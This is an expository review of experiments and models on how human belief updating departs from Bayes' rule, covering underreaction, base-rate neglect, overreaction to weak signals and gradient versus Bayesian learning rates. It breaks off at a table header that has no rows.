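# How human learning departs from Bayesian updating: gradient use, sensory overload, and over- and underestimation

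## Bayesian updating and how departures from it are measured

Bayesian updating means revising beliefs by Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that determines how much new evidence should change a belief. Since the 1960s psychologists, and later economists, have used the rule as a standard for human learning. They show people evidence, ask them what they now believe, and compare their answers with the beliefs calculated from the rule. People mostly change their beliefs in the right direction, but often too much or too little, and sometimes they seem to use only part of the evidence.

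*Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues, 2023), a paper on robots that teach people, lists three ways people might depart from Bayesian updating and cites one source for each. People might use gradient information, which usually means that they nudge a single best guess in the direction that reduces its error, without weighing the alternatives. The source for this is *Motion illusions as optimal percepts* (Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson, 2002), an odd choice, given its title, to support a departure from optimal inference. People might also leave part of an observation unused because of sensory overload, meaning that more arrives at once than they can process (the clinical sense of the term is different). For this the paper cites Mulder's 1999 work on tunnel-in-the-sky displays, which show a pilot the planned flight path as a tunnel.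 Finally, people might systematically over- or underestimate, for which the paper cites 2020 work by Reddy, Levine and Dragan on assisted perception. The list is a passing remark in the introduction, and the paper's method does not depend on it. Later sections check each source against the claim it supports.

### Bayes' rule and the bag of chips

Take two hypotheses, A and B. The prior is the probability a person gives to each of them before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability that the evidence would turn up if that hypothesis were true. In odds form, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

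posterior odds of A against B = likelihood ratio × prior odds of A against B

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence under hypothesis A divided by its probability under hypothesis B. Evidence that is equally probable under both hypotheses has a ratio of 1 and should not change the odds, even if it looks striking. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a probability of 3/4.

The classic example uses two bags of poker chips. One holds 700 red and 300 blue chips, the other 300 red and 700 blue. An experimenter picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips from it, returning each one before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. How probable is it that they came from the mostly red bag?

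The prior odds are 1 to 1. Each red chip is 7/3 times as probable from the mostly red bag as from the other, and each blue chip is 3/7 times as probable. The four blue chips therefore cancel four of the red ones, leaving four red chips. The likelihood ratio is (7/3)⁴, or about 30, so the posterior odds are about 30 to 1 and the probability that the bag is mostly red is about 0.97. Calculating the probability of the whole sample under each hypothesis gives the same ratio, since eight red and four blue chips have a probability of 0.231 if the bag is mostly red and 0.0078 if it is mostly blue.

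In a symmetric problem like this one, the posterior probability depends only on how many more red chips than blue are drawn. A sample of 54 red chips and 50 blue ones would therefore justify the same 0.97, though hardly anyone feels that it does. People intuitively attend to the proportion of red chips, which is two-thirds in the small sample and barely over half in the large one.

Most people's answer to the bag problem is far below 0.97. Ward Edwards, the psychologist who pioneered this research with his student Lawrence Phillips, described a version with urns in 1968. Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, a review of the experimental literature, cites Edwards as reporting that the usual intuitive answer is roughly 70 or 80 per cent. Edwards posed the problem as a hypothetical, so these figures describe common intuitions, not the answers of a particular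 group of participants. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave subjects a very similar problem, using decks in which two-thirds or one-third of the cards carried a given mark. Eight of the twelve cards drawn carried the mark. The median answer was 70 per cent, and the correct one is 94. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, had already found in three experiments that people usually updated less than Bayes' rule prescribes, and most later experiments of this kind found the same. Phillips and Edwards called this "conservatism", but it is now more often called underreaction.

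### Two weights

A gap between 0.97 and 0.75 is hard to compare with a gap between 0.60 and 0.55. Logarithms put both on one scale by turning the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. The log of the posterior odds equals the log of the likelihood ratio plus the log of the prior odds. The log likelihood ratio measures signal strength, which is how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. In natural logarithms, one red chip has a strength of 0.85 and the whole sample of twelve chips has a strength of 3.39.

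The economist David Grether, or Grether (1980), in *Bayes Rule as a Descriptive Model*, wanted to know whether people ignore prior information, as psychologists had argued. The regression that economists took over from that work gives each term of the sum its own weight:

log posterior odds = a × log likelihood ratio + b × log prior odds

To estimate a and b, a researcher collects many answers and fits a linear regression with a constant and an error term. A perfect Bayesian has a = 1 and b = 1. When a is below 1, the person treats the evidence as weaker than it is (underinference), and when a is above 1, the person treats it as stronger (overinference). When b is below 1, the person gives the prior too little weight (base-rate neglect), and at b = 0 the person reasons as though every problem began at even odds. Benjamin remarks that values of b above 1, which mean too much weight on the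 prior, are so rare that they have no accepted name.

In the bag problem the prior odds are even, so their logarithm is zero and b has no effect. An answer of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1, whose logarithm is 1.10, so a is 1.10 divided by 3.39, or about 0.32. An answer of 0.80 gives 0.41. An answer of 0.70 gives exactly 0.25, because a single red chip would justify odds of 7 to 3, so the person has treated a surplus of four chips as a surplus of one. These values fit a rule of thumb from *Conservatism in human information processing* (Edwards, 1968) that people need two to five observations to change their minds as much as one observation should.

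The two weights can affect beliefs in opposite directions, so it helps to distinguish overinference from overreaction. If the experimenter picks the mostly red bag only one time in five and then draws the same twelve chips, the correct posterior is 0.88. Someone who reads the chips perfectly (a = 1) but gives the prior half its proper weight (b = 0.5) will answer 0.94. That person has overreacted, because the belief moved further than it should have, but has not overinferred from the chips. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, use the two words largely interchangeably but note a subtle difference. Overinference is taking a signal to be more informative than a Bayesian would, and overreaction is the resulting behaviour of reacting too strongly. They stress the difference only where something else, such as base-rate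 neglect, might also make beliefs move too far. If the mostly red bag had been more likely from the start, the same neglect of the prior would have made the belief move too little.

When the priors are uneven, a single answer cannot show whether the weight on the evidence (a), the weight on the prior (b) or both are off. For example, if someone answers 0.75 in the problem with the one-in-five prior, that answer fits a = 0.73 with b = 1, but it also fits a = 0.5 with b = 0.43. *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* recounts how different researchers have attributed such errors to the prior, the likelihood or both. Two designs isolate a single weight. With even priors, any error must come from a, and with evidence equally probable under both hypotheses, any error must come from b. Otherwise the experimenter has to vary prior and evidence separately over many problems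 and estimate the two weights by regression.

Benjamin points out that a person who weights evidence and prior equally is not necessarily reasoning well. When a and b are both 0.5, the posterior in the bag problem is still too close to even odds. A person can neglect both base rates and evidence, so studies that report one kind of neglect do not contradict studies that report the other.

### What the weights leave open

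The number a describes a set of answers, not a fixed trait of the person who gave them. Kahneman and Tversky asked two further groups about the same decks of cards, changing only the size of the sample. With four marked cards and two unmarked ones, the correct answer is 80 per cent, and the median subject said 68. With forty and twenty, the correct answer is above 99.999 per cent, and the median subject said 70. Although the answers hardly differ, the regression formula gives an a of 0.54 for the small sample, 0.31 for the original twelve cards and 0.06 for the large one. A researcher who ran only the last version would report that people almost ignore evidence. Benjamin therefore uses the weights to describe deviations from Bayes' rule and looks elsewhere for their causes.

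Measurement noise can also look like bias. In most bag experiments the experimenter states the prior, so its value is known exactly. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) instead had participants form a prior from a grid and report it. Errors in such reports obscure the relation between prior and posterior, and an ordinary regression then tends to give a b that is too low, which looks like base-rate neglect. The paper corrected for this by using the actual prior as an instrument, a variable that is correlated with the reported prior but not with the reporting errors. Answers near certainty cause a related problem. On the log-odds scale the step from 0.99 to 0.999 is as large as the step from 0.5 to 0.91, so careless rounding near the top of the scale can outweigh a serious misjudgement in the middle, and an answer of exactly 100 per cent has no finite value.

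A person may be reasoning well even if their a is measured accurately and is below 1. *The Bayesian brain*, a chapter of the textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience*, models a mind that optimally balances accuracy against a penalty for changing beliefs, which grows with the distance between the new belief and the prior. The solution is Bayes' rule with the likelihood raised to the power 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the weight on that penalty. In the regression, this means a = 1/(1 + λ) and b = 1. The person who answered 0.75 in the bag problem behaves as if λ were about 2.1.

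The derivation is elegant and assumes very little about how the brain carries out the updating, but it cannot explain overinference because it never yields a value of a above 1. It also predicts full use of the prior. *The Bayesian brain* reports that the estimated weight on the prior is below 1, but by little enough to ignore, whereas Benjamin counts neglect of the prior among the main findings of the literature.

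### Learning from prediction errors

Most learning does not come as a choice between two bags. Someone steering an unfamiliar robot arm, or guessing how long the bus will take, estimates a quantity and corrects the estimate as observations come in. The natural measures for this are the prediction error, which is the difference between what the person observed and what the person expected, and the learning rate, the share of that error by which the estimate changes:

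new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × prediction error

If the estimate is 4, the observation is 10 and the learning rate is 0.5, the new estimate is 4 + 0.5 × (10 − 4) = 7. Gershman (2015), in *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning*, shows that two kinds of learner both follow this formula but differ in where the learning rate comes from.

A gradient learner adjusts its estimate to reduce half the squared prediction error. The gradient is the slope of that quantity with respect to the estimate, and it equals the prediction error with its sign reversed. A step downhill therefore moves the estimate by a fixed fraction of the error, called the learning rate. This is the Rescorla-Wagner model, for decades the standard account of how animals learn that one event predicts another. The learner stores only its best estimate, with no record of how uncertain that estimate is.

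The Bayesian learner keeps a best estimate and a variance, which expresses how far off the estimate might be. When prior and noise both follow the bell curve, the learning rate for the next observation is

current variance ÷ (current variance + noise variance)

The more uncertain a learner is, the more a new observation should change their estimate. Each observation lowers the variance of that estimate, and the learning rate falls with it. Engineers call the general version of this procedure the Kalman filter. Its calculated solution for a particular task can serve as an ideal observer, a standard against which to compare human answers.

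An example shows how much the two learners can differ. The true value is 10, the noise variance is 1, and every observation happens to be exactly 10. The Bayesian learner's prior has a mean of 0 and a variance of 4. The gradient learner starts at 0 and has a fixed learning rate of 0.3.

| Observation | Bayesian learning rate | Bayesian estimate | Gradient learner's rate | Gradient learner's estimate |
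|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.80 | 8.0 | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| 2nd | 0.44 | 8.9 | 0.30 | 5.1 |
| 3rd | 0.31 | 9.2 | 0.30 | 6.6 |
| 4th | 0.24 | 9.4 | 0.30 | 7.6 |
| 21st | 0.047 | 9.9 | 0.30 | 10.0 |

At the first observation, the gradient learner moves 3 units where Bayes' rule calls for 8, a severe underreaction. Its learning rate is below the Bayesian rate through the third observation and above it from the fourth. By the twenty-first, it gives each new observation more than six times the weight it deserves. The table doesn't show the effect of this because its observations contain no noise. If the twenty-first observation were 12 instead of 10, the Bayesian estimate would rise by 0.10 and the gradient learner's by 0.60. With ordinary noise, the gradient learner's estimate keeps fluctuating around the true value with a standard deviation of about 0.42. The same fixed rule therefore underreacts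 early and overreacts late, so an experimenter who recorded only the first trials would reach the opposite diagnosis from one who recorded only the last.

The table also helps in judging claims of systematic underestimation. After one observation, the Bayesian learner estimates 8.0 when the true value is 10. This gap is consistent with Bayes' rule because the learner's prior is centred on 0, and a person with a different prior would have a different gap. People's judgements of length and duration show the same pull toward the average, which psychologists call the central tendency effect. An underestimate can be called a departure from Bayes' rule only if one knows, or assumes, what the person expected beforehand, which is seldom possible outside the laboratory.

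Whether 0.3 is a bad learning rate depends on whether the learner believes the true value is stable or changing. The calculation above treats it as stable and all the scatter as noise. If the true value drifts (volatility), old observations go out of date and the Bayesian learning rate no longer falls toward zero. With a noise variance of 1 and a drift variance of about 0.13 per step, the rate levels off at 0.3. From then on, the Bayesian learner is indistinguishable from one with a fixed rate of 0.3, so a steady human learning rate of 0.3 could come from a crude rule applied to a stable world or a sound rule applied to a changing one.

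To tell the Rescorla-Wagner model and the Kalman filter apart, an experimenter has to change the learner's uncertainty without changing the prediction error. In animal conditioning, for example, an animal that first meets a stimulus such as a tone several times without reward is later slower to learn that the tone predicts reward. The Rescorla-Wagner model does not predict this slowdown, because an animal that expects no reward and gets none has no prediction error to learn from. In the Kalman filter, the unrewarded trials still reduce uncertainty about the tone, so later prediction errors change the animal's estimate less. Gershman reproduced the slowdown in a simulation that assumed an animal's response rate depends only on the reward it expects, a simplification he acknowledged is false. The Kalman filter also explains why a pause between the unrewarded trials and the training weakens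 the effect. A learner that assumes the tone's relation to reward drifts over time becomes less certain of it during the pause.

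## Experiments in which the probabilities are stated

In a bag-and-chip experiment, the participant is given every number that Bayes' rule requires, so the correct answer can be calculated exactly, which is rarely possible outside the laboratory. Benjamin pooled the results of these experiments in his review. Augenblick and colleagues count 500 experimental conditions from 21 papers in the published version. All of these conditions involve two possible states with mirror-image odds, like the 70:30 and 30:70 bags of the classic problem.

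The main result is that people underreact to evidence. In problems with even priors, Benjamin estimates the weight on the evidence (a) at 0.20, using 16 papers whose participants saw the whole sample at once. In experiments that paid people for accurate answers, it is 0.38. Both figures understate how well people interpret a single chip, because the most extreme problems have the most influence on a regression line. Here those are the problems with large samples and lopsided bags, where people underreact most. After a single draw, the average a is 0.70, or 0.86 with payment.

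Three features determine how strong a sample from mirror-image bags is:

signal strength = sample size × surplus share × strength of one chip

A sample's strength is the product of its size, its surplus share (the surplus of one colour divided by the sample size) and the strength of one chip. In the bag problem this is 12 × 4/12 × 0.85, or 3.39. Benjamin estimated how strongly people's answers respond to each feature by giving each its own exponent, which would be 1 for a perfect Bayesian. The exponent was 0.85 for the surplus share, 0.41 for sample size and 0.39 for the strength of one chip. Doubling a sample without changing its proportions should double its strength, but in this fit it raises the strength people act on by only a third. Nine papers varied only sample size, and all nine found more underreaction to larger samples.

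Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky showed that people may pay little attention to the composition of the bags. They asked people how probable a hypothesis was when eight of twelve observations favoured it. When such an observation had a 60 per cent chance under that hypothesis and a 25 per cent chance under the other, the correct answer was 98 per cent and the median answer was 70 per cent. When the chances were 60 and 50 per cent, the correct answer fell to 64 per cent but the median answer fell only to 66 per cent. Neglecting the composition of the bags thus produced a large underreaction in the first problem and a slight overreaction in the second.

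Some of this may arise because people update properly but have a misspecified model of what samples look like. In 1968 Peterson, DuCharme and Edwards asked 24 undergraduates which bag a sample came from and how probable each possible sample was for a given bag. For samples of five and eight chips, the students spread their probabilities too evenly, as if unusual samples were more common than they are. Applying Bayes' rule to those mistaken probabilities gave almost exactly the answers that the students had given about the bags. A second study, with 17 participants, had the same result.

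The explanation fails for a single chip. People underreact to single chips too, though hardly anyone could think that the chance of drawing red from a bag with 70 per cent red chips is anything other than 70 per cent. DuCharme suspected that participants avoid answers near 0 or 100 per cent. In his experiments they were close to Bayesian when the correct answer lay between about 27 and 73 per cent, and too cautious beyond that range. Benjamin accepts that this avoidance contributes to underreaction but shows that it cannot fully explain it. Samples of 3 out of 3, 4 out of 5, 6 out of 9 and 10 out of 17 all contain three more of one outcome than of the other, and so justify the same belief. A fixed reluctance to give extreme answers would affect them all equally, but Griffin and Tversky's participants gave more moderate answers for the larger samples.

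### Base-rate neglect

The best-known evidence that people give the prior too little weight comes from Kahneman and Tversky's engineer problem of 1973. They described a man called Jack, whose hobbies included carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles, and asked how likely he was to be an engineer and not a lawyer. One group was told that the description came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, the other that it came from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The likelihood ratio of the description is unknown, but it is the same for both groups, so the odds that Jack is an engineer should be 5.4 times as high in the first group as in the second. *Base-Rate Neglect* (Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin, 2019) gives the average answers, for Jack and four similar descriptions, as 55 and 50 per cent. These odds differ by a factor of only 1.2, which corresponds to a weight on the prior (b)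 of about 0.12. Participants who received no description gave the base rate, so they had understood it.

In another famous problem, respondents are given all the probabilities they need. In a city where 85 per cent of cabs are blue and 15 per cent green, a witness to an accident identifies the cab as green, and tests show that the witness names the right colour 80 per cent of the time. The correct probability that the cab was green is 41 per cent. When Bar-Hillel posed the problem, 36 per cent of respondents answered 80, which is the witness's accuracy and ignores the shares of blue and green cabs. Only about 10 per cent came close to 41. Around 5 per cent made the opposite mistake, ignoring the witness and answering 15.

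Small changes to the story alter how much people neglect the base rate. Bar-Hillel replaced the witness's identification of the cab with a report of hearing an intercom, which 80 per cent of green cabs and 20 per cent of blue ones had. The arithmetic stayed the same, but the neglect largely disappeared. Tversky and Kahneman found far less neglect when they said that 85 per cent of cab *accidents* involved blue cabs. Bar-Hillel concluded that people use a base rate to the extent that it seems relevant to the case. People have some reason to doubt its relevance in the original version, since a company's share of the cabs may differ from its share of the accidents.

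Bag experiments avoid this ambiguity and still show the effect. Benjamin's pooled estimate of b is 0.60, or 0.43 in paid experiments, so payment evidently does not eliminate base-rate neglect. When people report a new belief after every draw, so that the prior for each draw is their own previous answer, b averages 0.88 and a averages 0.53. Reviews of the wider literature find that base-rate neglect weakens but does not disappear when problems use counts of cases instead of probabilities.

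Griffin and Tversky's coin experiment shows the effect of both weights. Participants had to judge from ten spins whether a coin lands heads 60 or 40 per cent of the time. The table gives the median answer in per cent, with the correct answer in brackets.

| Prior probability that the coin favours heads | 5 heads | 6 heads | 7 heads | 8 heads | 9 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23 (10) | 45 (20) | 60 (36) | 80 (55) | 85 (74) |
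| 50% | 50 (50) | 60 (69) | 70 (84) | 80 (92) | 90 (96) |
| 90% | 60 (90) | 70 (95) | 85 (98) | 93 (99) | 99 (99.6) |

Five heads out of ten carry no information, yet they lowered a 90 per cent belief to 60. Six heads favour the hypothesis, but the belief still fell, to 70. Benjamin and colleagues call this the extreme moderation effect and derive it from base-rate neglect, since neglecting a strong prior lowers the belief more than weak supporting evidence can raise it. Base-rate neglect would also affect a patient who has a 5 per cent chance of a disease and takes a test that is right 90 per cent of the time. If the patient ignored the base rate completely, a positive result would raise the belief to 90 per cent instead of 32, and a negative result would raise it to 10 per cent instead of lowering it to below 1. Neglecting the prior thus makes beliefs swing too widely and leaves them, on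 average, too uncertain.

The coin data also show how easily researchers can confuse the two weights. For a prior of 67 per cent, Benjamin and colleagues first calculated b assuming that participants weighted the spins correctly. This gave negative values, as low as −1.51, as if participants had treated a prior in favour of heads as evidence for tails. Once they allowed for underreaction to the spins, b was between 0 and 0.31.

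### Very weak signals

In Benjamin's collection, every experiment that gave participants a single signal used bags at least as lopsided as 60:40. A chip from such a bag is fairly strong evidence by everyday standards. Augenblick and colleagues suspected that underreaction might turn into overreaction when the evidence was weaker, and they ran three experiments to test this.

For the first, in March 2021, they recruited 500 people online. A computer chose between a green deck with more spades and a purple deck with more diamonds, each with probability 1/2, and showed one card. Participants then stated the chance that it came from each deck. Over twelve rounds the decks varied from almost evenly mixed to about 95:5. In a few rounds both decks had the same composition, and 96 per cent of participants who saw such a card answered exactly 50 per cent, so they felt no compulsion to change their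 minds. When the card was informative, nearly everyone moved in the right direction. The strength that people acted on followed a simple curve:

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

The curve crosses the Bayesian line at a strength of 0.58, the strength of one card from a 64:36 deck. People overreacted to weaker cards and underreacted to stronger ones. The table shows what the fitted curve gives for a few decks.

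| Composition of the deck | True strength | Weight on the signal (a) | Correct answer | Answer on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.5 : 49.5 | 0.02 | 2.25 | 50.5% | 51.1% |
| 55 : 45 | 0.20 | 1.29 | 55.0% | 56.4% |
| 64 : 36 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 70 : 30 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 70.0% | 68.5% |
| 88 : 12 | 2.00 | 0.75 | 88.1% | 81.6% |
| 95 : 5 | 3.00 | 0.68 | 95.3% | 88.4% |

People treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were. The resulting error was only about half a percentage point, whereas underreaction to the strongest cards produced an error of seven points. Overreaction to weak signals matters mainly where many such signals arrive, as in the betting and options markets that Augenblick and colleagues also studied.

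With even priors, a participant who wanted to acknowledge a faint signal might have picked a round number just above 50. Partly to test whether the result was robust, Augenblick and colleagues ran a second experiment in March 2024 with 500 people and priors of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. They set the prior by having the computer choose among two, three or four decks, only one of which was green. The same pattern appeared, with an exponent of 0.61 instead of 0.76 and a crossing point at a 68:32 deck. It also held for a prior of 1/3, where the natural starting point is not a round number.

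The weight on the prior was 0.98 in this experiment, compared with Benjamin's pooled estimate of 0.60. The design may explain the difference, since participants could see the prior in the number of decks. The slight neglect of the prior appeared only with strong signals, so it cannot explain the overreaction to weak signals. Allowing for it hardly changed the curve.

The third experiment, in April 2024, used basketball instead of cards. Augenblick and colleagues gave 500 fans of the NBA, the American professional league, a score, the time left and a team's actual probability of winning from that position. The fans then learned whether the next shot went in and gave a new probability. They did this for four possessions in a row in each quarter of the game. The researchers compared the fans' answers with an online calculator that estimates a team's chances from past games. A basket is weak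 evidence of who will win in the first quarter and becomes strong evidence near the end. Fans gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times the weight that the calculator implied and fourth-quarter events less than two-thirds of it, switching from overreaction to underreaction around the third quarter.

The fitted exponent was only 0.41, so fans were even less sensitive to signal strength than the card players. Their curve, with a multiplier of 0.40, crosses the Bayesian line at a strength of about 0.21, equivalent to one card from a 55:45 deck. The card players therefore overreacted to a signal of strength 0.4, while the fans underreacted to it, which means that no fixed threshold separates the two biases.

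### Shrinking towards a middling strength

Augenblick and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that people know which way a signal points but not how strong it is. If signals of strength 0.2 and 2 are equally common and a person cannot tell them apart, the best guess is always 1.1. That is more than five times the strength of the weak signal and little more than half that of the strong one. Someone with a rough sense of strength will do better but should still move each estimate part of the way towards the typical strength, because an unusually high or low estimate is probably too extreme.

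In the exact version, the strengths a person expects to meet follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and so do the errors in estimating them. Apart from small correction terms, the best judgement is a weighted average:

log perceived strength = β × log own estimate + (1 − β) × log expected strength

β = variance of strengths ÷ (variance of strengths + variance of errors)

The formula for β has the same form as the Bayesian learning rate for a noisy observation, with the strength of the evidence as the uncertain quantity. Averaging over a person's errors gives the power curve fitted above, with β as its exponent. The card players' exponent of 0.76 would mean that the variance of the errors was about a third of the variance of the strengths. For the basketball fans' 0.41, the variance of the errors would have to be about 1.4 times the variance of the strengths.

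On this account, people who break Bayes' rule when judged by the stated numbers may be applying it to their own uncertain reading of those numbers. The experiments do not show that they do so optimally. Augenblick and colleagues prove that any rule, Bayesian or not, produces the same reversal if it puts the final judgement between the expected strength and the person's own estimate.

If imprecise estimates cause the effect, it should be larger when people are less precise. It was larger among participants whose weights varied more from question to question, in the earlier rounds, and among those who did worse on a short test of reflective reasoning. These are correlations, and each proxy for imprecision could measure something else, such as effort. A greater weakness is that the theory doesn't specify what strength people expect, so it predicts that there is a crossing point but not where.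 The crossing point was 64:36, 68:32 and 55:45 in the three experiments. Augenblick and colleagues acknowledge that they offer only a general account of the strength people expect.

### Doubt, attention and the question asked

Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber had proposed a closely related explanation in 2023. They asked people how certain they were of their answers and found that those who were less certain responded less to the information. In their account, people who doubt their own reasoning stay near the prior. This fits the underreaction in most bag experiments, but it predicts an answer between 50 and 55 per cent for a 55:45 deck, while the curve from the card experiment gives 56.4. Enke and Graeber had not tested signals that weak.

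Augenblick and colleagues borrowed the measure of doubt for their second card experiment. Participants who reported more doubt seemed to show more of the whole pattern, including the overreaction to weak signals, though the statistical evidence was modest. Doubt therefore seems to make people insensitive to signal strength, but it doesn't always keep their answers near the prior. The value toward which they pull their answers probably depends on what they doubt. A person who is unsure even of the direction of the news has good reason to stay near the prior, and the model of Augenblick and colleagues predicts underreaction in that case.

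Most laboratory problems have only two possible answers, fewer than most real problems. In *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024) varied the number of bags from two to eleven. With two equally likely bags people generally underreacted, but with three the majority overreacted, and the overreaction grew with every increase up to eleven. Ba and colleagues' explanation is that people first focus on the few bags that a signal brings to mind, which are the ones most typical of it, and then process the evidence imprecisely, which weakens their response. The imprecision has the larger effect with two bags, because there is little to leave out, but the focus on extreme bags has the larger effect when there are many.

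Adding bags can also weaken the signal, so the reversal alone does not establish the role of attention. Suppose an asset is equally likely to be good, with a 70 per cent chance of rising in price each period, or bad, with a 30 per cent chance. After one rise, the probability of another should go from 50 to 58 per cent. If there are also three intermediate types, with chances of 40, 50 and 60 per cent, and all five types are equally likely, it should go only to 54. A person who moved to 56 in both cases would underreact in the first and overreact in the second simply by not adjusting for the difference. Better evidence for attention is that participants gave too much probability to the particular bags the theory predicts they would. Ba and colleagues also report that imprecise processing alone explains the data much less well once there are three bags.

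Their results with uneven priors and two bags are harder to interpret. People overreacted to surprising signals and underreacted to expected ones, and some moved in the wrong direction. The attention model predicts this, but so does ordinary base-rate neglect. For example, with a prior of 80 per cent, 70:30 bags, and weights of a = 0.7 and b = 0.5, a chip that supports the prior lowers the belief to 78 per cent instead of raising it to 90. A chip against the prior lowers the belief to about 53 per cent instead of 63.

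Bastianello and Imas (2026), in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains*, give a broader account of what people neglect. A signal's strength depends on several features of the problem, and people start from an expectation formed by experience and adjust it only for the features they attend to. Neglecting one feature produces the familiar pattern in which people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones. If they neglect several, they may instead overreact to both, because insensitivity to one feature can make them too sensitive to another. They report experiments that support the model.

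Benjamin's pooled data fit the first half of this account. All three exponents are below 1, so people are partly insensitive to the size of the sample, its proportions and the composition of the bags. The data show no excess sensitivity, which would require an exponent above 1, but averaging over many experiments could hide it. The idea that people respond to several features also helps explain why they underreact to single chips, which is puzzling if they neglect only sample size and treat every sample as medium-sized. A single chip is a small sample, but it was not weak evidence because the bags were lopsided.

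Augenblick and colleagues reach a similar result from their own model. If the strength of a signal is the average, in logarithms, of many equally variable components, and a person takes in only some of them, then β is the fraction taken in. If this model is right, the card players used about three-quarters of the relevant information and the basketball fans about two-fifths. These fractions are inferred from the curve, because no one measured the participants' attention. The model does show that leaving part of an observation unused could be enough to make a person overestimate some signals and underestimate others.

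Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that the same person will treat the same signal as weak when answering one question and strong when answering another, which none of these accounts predicts as it stands. They told participants about a firm whose monthly share-price growth averaged 100 if the firm was good and 0 if it was bad, with random scatter. After seeing one month's growth, participants answered either how likely the firm was to be good or what growth they expected next month. Because the averages were 100 and 0, the correct answers to the two questions were the same number. For example, if growth is 80, the standard deviation of the scatter is 100 and the firm was equally likely to be good or bad beforehand, it now has a 57 per cent chance of being good and the correct forecast is 57.

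When judging the firm, participants underreacted in 61 per cent of answers and overreacted in 24 per cent. When forecasting, they underreacted in 40 per cent and overreacted in 54 per cent. Three shortcuts accounted for much of the difference between the two tasks. In the example above, a participant might leave the belief at 50, forecast 100 as though the firm were certainly good, or repeat the 80 just observed. Participants left the belief unchanged in 30 per cent of their judgements of the firm and 22 per cent of their forecasts. They treated the firm's type as certain in 20 per cent of forecasts and repeated the latest observation in 12 per cent, but rarely did either when judging the firm.

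Harder arithmetic does not seem to explain the gap. Fan and colleagues showed participants their own judgements of the firm while they made the matching forecasts, which left only a simple average to compute, and the gap barely changed. In a treatment reported in a 2021 draft, they explained that the firm's revenue would go up next month only if the firm was good, then asked whether it would go up. That made it obvious that the two questions were equivalent, and the gap vanished, with people underreacting equally to both. In the 2024 version, they add two influences on the choice of shortcut. People tend to use a number that resembles the one they have to give, and they overreact less when the outcome they are estimating lies in the past. In the summary of the version published in *Econometrica* in 2026, they mention only the resemblance.

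Benjamin's pooled estimates describe how people judge hidden causes. Given these results, the estimates may not apply to how people predict what will happen next.

### Arithmetic errors and mistaken beliefs

The averages in this literature may not describe any individual participant. Several papers in Benjamin's review found that one-third to one-half of participants did not change their belief at all after a signal. If half of a group ignores the evidence and the other half follows Bayes' rule exactly, the average a is 0.5, though nobody has that weight. Gonzalez-Fernandez (2024), in *Belief Bias Identification*, estimated a wide range of updating biases together in one experiment. All of them were present, in combinations that differed from person to person. A study designed to detect one bias may therefore attribute the effects of several others to it.

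A more basic problem is that a wrong answer to a numerical question need not express a wrong belief. In the coin experiment with even priors, the median answers to six, seven, eight and nine heads were 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent, which are the proportions of heads. Participants may have believed these answers, or they may have had no idea how to combine the numbers and reported the proportion instead. Phillips and Edwards also found that people gave less extreme answers as probabilities than as odds, although the two express the same belief.

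Training experiments point to the same ambiguity. Donnell and DuCharme told participants the correct probability after each of 60 problems, and their underreaction disappeared, with almost all of the change coming in the first ten. The experimenters then switched to a kind of problem that untrained people tend to get right, and the trained participants overreacted. They had apparently learned to give higher numbers without getting better at judging evidence.

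Augenblick and colleagues used decks of 337 or 1,665 cards to make the arithmetic awkward, so that participants would be unsure of the signal's strength. Their card experiments therefore cannot separate uncertainty about what a card means from difficulty in dividing 202 by 337. The basketball experiment largely avoids this problem, because the fans had no fractions to work out. They were less sensitive to signal strength than the card players, so difficulty with division cannot fully explain the low sensitivity. But the correct answers in the basketball experiment were estimates from past games, so a fan who thinks an early basket matters more than the calculator does may be updating correctly from a different view of basketball.

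## Experiments on learning from a stream of outcomes

Outside the laboratory, people rarely know the probabilities of outcomes in advance. They learn how long a commute takes, for example, by making it repeatedly. A second group of experiments copies this situation. Participants aren't told any probabilities. They predict a quantity, see the outcome and revise their prediction, often hundreds of times.

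The learning rate for each trial is the revision divided by the prediction error that preceded it. Because the experimenters generated the outcomes, they can also calculate the rate an ideal observer would have used.

### When the learning rate should rise

While a quantity is stable, the best prediction is the average of all outcomes so far, which means a learning rate of 1/2 for the second outcome, 1/3 for the third and so on.

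Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, emphasise that when a quantity drifts steadily, the best learning rate depends on how volatility compares with noise. If the best rate is 0.3, quadrupling the variance of the drift raises it to 0.50, while quadrupling the variance of the noise lowers it to 0.16. Quadrupling both leaves it at 0.3, even though the outcomes now vary twice as widely. A learner therefore has to work out how much of the variation in outcomes comes from drift and how much comes from noise.

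Many experiments use sudden jumps instead of a drift. After each outcome the learner has to judge whether a jump has just happened, and Bayes' rule gives the odds:

odds of a jump = (probability of the outcome after a jump ÷ probability of the outcome without one) × prior odds of a jump

An approximately Bayesian model described in *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* turns this judgement into a learning rate:

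learning rate = p + (1 − p) × u

Here p is the probability that a jump has happened, and u is the right learning rate if no jump has happened. The table applies the formula to outcomes between 0 and 300, with a jump on 4 per cent of trials. The learner has seen nine outcomes since the last jump, so u is 0.1.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Prediction error | Probability of a jump | Best learning rate |
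|---|---|---|---|
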